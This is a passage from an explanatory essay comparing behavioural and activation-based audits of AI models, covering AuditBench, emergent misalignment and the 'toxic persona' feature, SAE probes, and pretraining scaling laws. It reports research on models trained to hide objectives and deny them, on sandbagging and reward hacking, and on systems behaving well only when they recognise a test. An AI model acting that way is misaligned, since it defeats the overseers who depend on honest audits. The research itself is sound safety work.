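To compare the two approaches fairly, researchers need AI systems whose hidden tendencies they already know. In an auditing game, they train a network to misbehave in a particular way and to deny it, then give it to investigators who don't know what the misbehaviour is. Some investigators can only send the network text and read its replies, while others can also read and alter its activations. If the second group finds the hidden behaviour more often, access to the activations has helped.

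### Auditing games

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game with a network they had trained to conceal its objective. The objective was reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found it. Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran another game in which some networks deliberately did badly in tests of their abilities. Investigators who could only exchange text with the networks could not identify which ones were doing this.

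People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and gave it 56 networks to audit. Each network was trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety, subtly favouring Russia's interests, or praising everything Anthropic's researchers showed it while treating other people normally. Some networks learned their behaviour from sample conversations that demonstrated it. Others learned it from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the network had shown it, a method inspired by the earlier game. The researchers then trained each network not to confess, using either a milder or a harsher method.

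The agent could always chat with the network, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another AI system judged whether any was right. The agent audited every network 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | What it uses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Behaviour | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the network to continue, many prompts generated automatically | Behaviour | 58.0% |
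| The network writes the user's messages, many prompts generated automatically | Behaviour | 53.2% |
| The first words of the network's reply, many prompts generated automatically | Behaviour | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the automatic prompts | Behaviour | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automatic auditor | Behaviour | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the network more honest | Activations | 22.3% |

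The three best tools were all behavioural. They take the network out of the assistant role in which it learned to hide things. For example, one network invented users who worked at Anthropic when the agent made it write the user's messages. The agent then tested how the network treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. No tool that uses activations helped with this behaviour.

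Those tools did help with some networks. Among networks that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, five such tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. One of these networks was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this once in 16 runs by chatting alone, 8 times with a sparse autoencoder that had picked out features related to AI governance, and 15 times with either of two behavioural tools. On networks with the harsher training, the agent did slightly worse with the tools that use activations than with no tool, and on networks that had also learned from conversations, hardly any tool of either kind helped.

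The benchmark measures whether the agent succeeds, but the agent can fail even when the evidence it needs is available. One network cheated on programming problems by writing answers that passed the tests without solving the problems. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, yet the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent also misread good behavioural evidence. Petri's summaries plainly described a network that grew more excited as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

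The comparison was also uneven because the best behavioural tools used a second AI system to write prompts suited to the investigation, whereas the autoencoder and two similar tools read activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts. Without the tailored prompts, the same behavioural tools did no better than chatting. So the table is good evidence about which tools help an agent of this kind today, but weaker evidence about how much an investigator could learn from the activations.

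Sheshadri and colleagues also note that their networks may be unusually easy to audit from the inside, because brief training on one narrow behaviour leaves readable traces. In work they cite, Julian Minder and colleagues had an AI agent compare a model's activations from before and after such training. This agent identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only ask the model questions.

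Behavioural tests can also mislead, because a network may behave differently when it recognises a test. In November 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR published in its *Notes* a report by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor on 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether AI systems behave as their developers intend, and 36 tests of ability. Recent systems can increasingly tell alignment tests from ability tests, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. If a system behaves well whenever it recognises an alignment test, more tests of the same kind will only make a false conclusion look more secure. Investigators would then need more realistic tests or some other kind of evidence.

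### A hidden character

The best case for looking inside AI systems involves a set of seemingly unrelated behaviours. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on programming answers with security flaws. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions that weren't about programming, a result they called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, money and several other subjects. GPT-4o trained on bad car-maintenance advice, for example, suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money. The effect also appeared after reinforcement learning, in which the network gets a score for each answer rather than examples to copy. An observer could list these results as separate regularities, but nothing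 in the car-maintenance advice would lead them to expect the suggestion to rob a bank.

The OpenAI team looked for a common cause with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few features:

activations ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a feature, a fixed direction in activation space that the autoencoder has learned, and each *f* is how strongly that feature is active. In a common version, training keeps both the error in this sum and the total of the strengths small. Suppose two units have activations (3, 4). The autoencoder could write this as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a total strength of 7. If it has also learned the direction (0.6, 0.8), it can write 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a total of 5. The second version uses one feature instead of two and has a smaller total, so training favours it. Researchers then look at the texts that activate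 a feature most strongly and try to say what it represents.

Wang and colleagues' autoencoder had 2.1 million features. They narrowed these down as follows:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned network on 44 questions that tend to bring out misalignment, and list the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
2. Add each of these features to the original network's activations, and see whether it starts to misbehave.
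3. Subtract the most effective ones from the misaligned networks' activations, and see whether they stop.

Ten features stood out. The strongest, which the team named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on role-play prompts meant to get round a network's safety training. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it suppressed the fine-tuned networks' misbehaviour.

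This suggests a mechanism. While learning to predict text, the network learns to imitate many kinds of character, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a bad character, because such a character makes those answers more likely. The network's output then also reflects that character's other habits, including its views on robbing banks. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning networks.

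The feature also predicted problems that the behavioural test missed. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad answers into otherwise good training data, the toxic persona feature was already more active when 5 per cent of the answers were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score first rose above zero at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. In another experiment, a network trained to cheat on programming tasks scored zero on the same test, but the feature was more active than before, and further tests found that the network had become more deceptive.

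These results are impressive, but the comparison is biased in the feature's favour, because the team chose it from 2.1 million others using networks they already knew were misaligned. They acknowledged that the job would be harder for an auditor who didn't know what to look for. When they ranked the features without using the misalignment questions, the toxic persona and three sarcastic personas were still among the top 100, but an auditor would have to work out which of the 100 mattered. A score of zero on 44 questions also doesn't rule out rare misbehaviour, so a larger behavioural test might have given the same early warning.

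There is also more than one hidden variable. Adding the toxic persona feature produced more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while adding one of the sarcasm features did produce errors. Networks fine-tuned on different data also showed different mixes of misbehaviour, and none matched the pattern of any single feature. By the reasoning that applies to Neal Miller's thirst experiments, these differences imply several variables. The persona features group the behaviours into a few families without reducing them to one cause.

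Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later found similar features in a study of four networks with public weights, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening single features raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62 per cent, and weakening them brought misaligned networks back almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the likely source of these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

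A feature found by comparing a network before and after it goes wrong may only describe the change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the relevant directions before any misaligned network exists, and comparing interventions on them with interventions on random directions. But the mechanism is not settled. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), harmful fine-tuning may damage the network's ability to keep different characters apart, rather than strengthen a bad one. The paper proposes an experiment that might distinguish the two accounts, in which researchers would fine-tune a network on harmful data while training it to keep answering questionnaires as before when it plays other characters. If its normal character still turned bad, the damage would not be needed to explain the effect.

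### When a simple probe does better

Sparse autoencoders have done worse against simpler methods. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) described them as an effective way to discover interpretable features. A year later, several of the same researchers at Google DeepMind were much less hopeful.

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared two detectors of harmful intent in users' requests, both of which used the network's activations. One was an ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations. The other took a weighted sum of a few of the sparse autoencoder's features. On requests that used new tricks to get past a network's safeguards, the probe was nearly perfect and the features did worse. The team had expected the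 features to do better here, since a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. Partly because of this result, they moved away from basic research on sparse autoencoders.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports a broader comparison. Detectors that used autoencoder features sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. The paper also tests autoencoders on tasks where they seemed to have a natural advantage, such as spotting misleading patterns and bad labels in a dataset, and simple methods without them did about as well.

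This is less surprising in hindsight, because an autoencoder calculates its features from the activations. The features can't contain information that the activations lack, and they usually lose some. They can help a detector only by presenting the information in a more convenient form, which is unnecessary if a plain weighted sum of the activations already works.

The features may also be the wrong ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well using features that have little to do with what produced them. Training autoencoders largely for reconstruction does not rule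 this out, and *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* likewise warns that reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness.

The probe that won also read activations, so these results don't favour behavioural tests over internal ones. They show that internal evidence can be useful without an explanation. A probe for harmful intent is a descriptive law that links a pattern of activations to a kind of request. Like a barometer, it can be reliable even if the pattern has no effect on what the network does next, and that is enough for a company that only wants to block harmful requests.

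But a probe needs labelled examples, so somebody has to know what it should detect. Nobody could have trained a probe for the toxic persona before realising that fine-tuning a model on bad advice about cars might bring out such a persona. Wang and colleagues said that the autoencoder immediately gave them hypotheses to test, and that they made progress faster with it than with simpler methods. Suggesting hypotheses is a more modest role than predicting behaviour better than other methods do, and the AuditBench results show that even this help isn't guaranteed, since the autoencoder helped with AI regulation but gave the agent little benefit overall.

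### A law without a mechanism

AI companies also rely on a regularity that almost nobody explains by looking inside a network. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. If *p* is always one half, the loss is 0.69. A lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, called this kind of training a "much simpler and less interpretable process" than the methods that later harness it. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.)

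Loss falls in a regular way as networks get bigger and train on more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to the results of many training runs:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of tokens in the training text, and *A*, *B* and *E* are constants. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the network and its training text became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The computing power needed is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. If engineers divide it optimally between a bigger network and more text, the part of the loss above *E* is proportional to (computing power)^−0.15. Using ten times as much computing power therefore reduces that part of the loss by about 30 per cent.

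The law therefore suggests a slowdown. If that part of the loss starts at 1, successive tenfold increases in computing power reduce it to 0.70, 0.49 and 0.35. The improvements are 0.30, 0.21 and 0.15, so each is smaller than the last despite taking ten times as much computing power. If a company's computing power grew by the same factor every year, its loss would fall more and more slowly.

OpenAI's figures did the opposite. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, for METR, 2026) examines the loss of 13 OpenAI networks on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the probability that a network typically gave to the right token rose by 2 per cent a year before February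 2026 and by 17 per cent a year afterwards.

### What changed in 2026

Hoffmann's formula does not include dates. To forecast 2026 from it, we have to assume a growth rate for computing power, and also that the training recipe will stay the same or improve at a steady rate. The acceleration shows that at least one of these assumptions was wrong, but not that the formula fails for a fixed recipe. This is Hempel's problem of provisoes again, since the prediction needed assumptions that the law does not supply.

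The recipe does change. *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from Hoffmann's formula and adds terms for improvements over time in how networks use their weights and data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public recipes and collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025 in small training runs. Better text cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better network designs by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44. These results come from small networks and easy tests, and may not hold for large networks. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that some improvements do little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In such cases, recipe and computing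 power can't be treated as separate factors.

How surprising the acceleration is depends on how fast effective computing power, a single quantity combining computing power and recipe, was growing before. By Hoffmann's formula, loss falls seven times as fast if the yearly growth factor of this quantity is raised to the seventh power. If it had been tripling every year, it would now have to grow about 2,200-fold a year, which is hard to believe. If it had been growing by only 50% a year, it would have to grow about 17-fold, which a company might manage briefly with much larger training runs and a backlog of improvements.

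There is some evidence for the second possibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then began to fall steeply with GPT-5.3. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Once it solved the problem, it could apply the research and computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. On this account, the slow period was the unusual one, and the steep fall is partly OpenAI catching up. gw does not claim to be certain, but thinks any rival explanation has to improve on this one. If it is right, the fall should ease once the backlog is used up, and future figures could test this.

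Some of the break may come from the measurements. Mowshowitz reports a worry that the figures do not correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and the figures would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That would make the early line too flat and exaggerate the contrast with 2026, though it could not produce the later fall. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the whole shape of the curve might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

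Even a perfect forecast of loss would not be enough to predict behaviour. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is useful for predicting how strong a network will be after pretraining, but does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. For example, Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. The mismatch also occurs in the other direction, since in 2026 the loss figures broke their trend but two indices of capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, that AI systems differ in how much they gain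 from producing longer answers.

A smooth loss curve can also hide abrupt changes within a single training run. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* describes networks whose loss falls steadily while they switch back and forth, often suddenly, between matching surface patterns and applying a more general rule.

Knowing the mechanism behind the scaling law might have helped OpenAI's engineers judge which changes to the training recipe were worth trying on a large scale. A simple candidate is that predicting text takes many separate pieces of knowledge, some needed constantly and most only rarely, and that networks learn the common ones first. If the *k*-th piece is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^1.5, then learning four times as many pieces halves the remaining loss. A mechanism like this would explain the curve's shape and why it should shift when engineers choose better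 text.

A theory of why loss falls would not have enabled anyone to predict that the break would come in February 2026. The date depended on when a company would repair its training process and how much computing power it would then use, and no account of a network's internals includes those facts. A forecaster in 2025 who knew that OpenAI had been struggling to scale up pretraining would have had good reason to doubt that the gentle slope would continue, even without such a theory.
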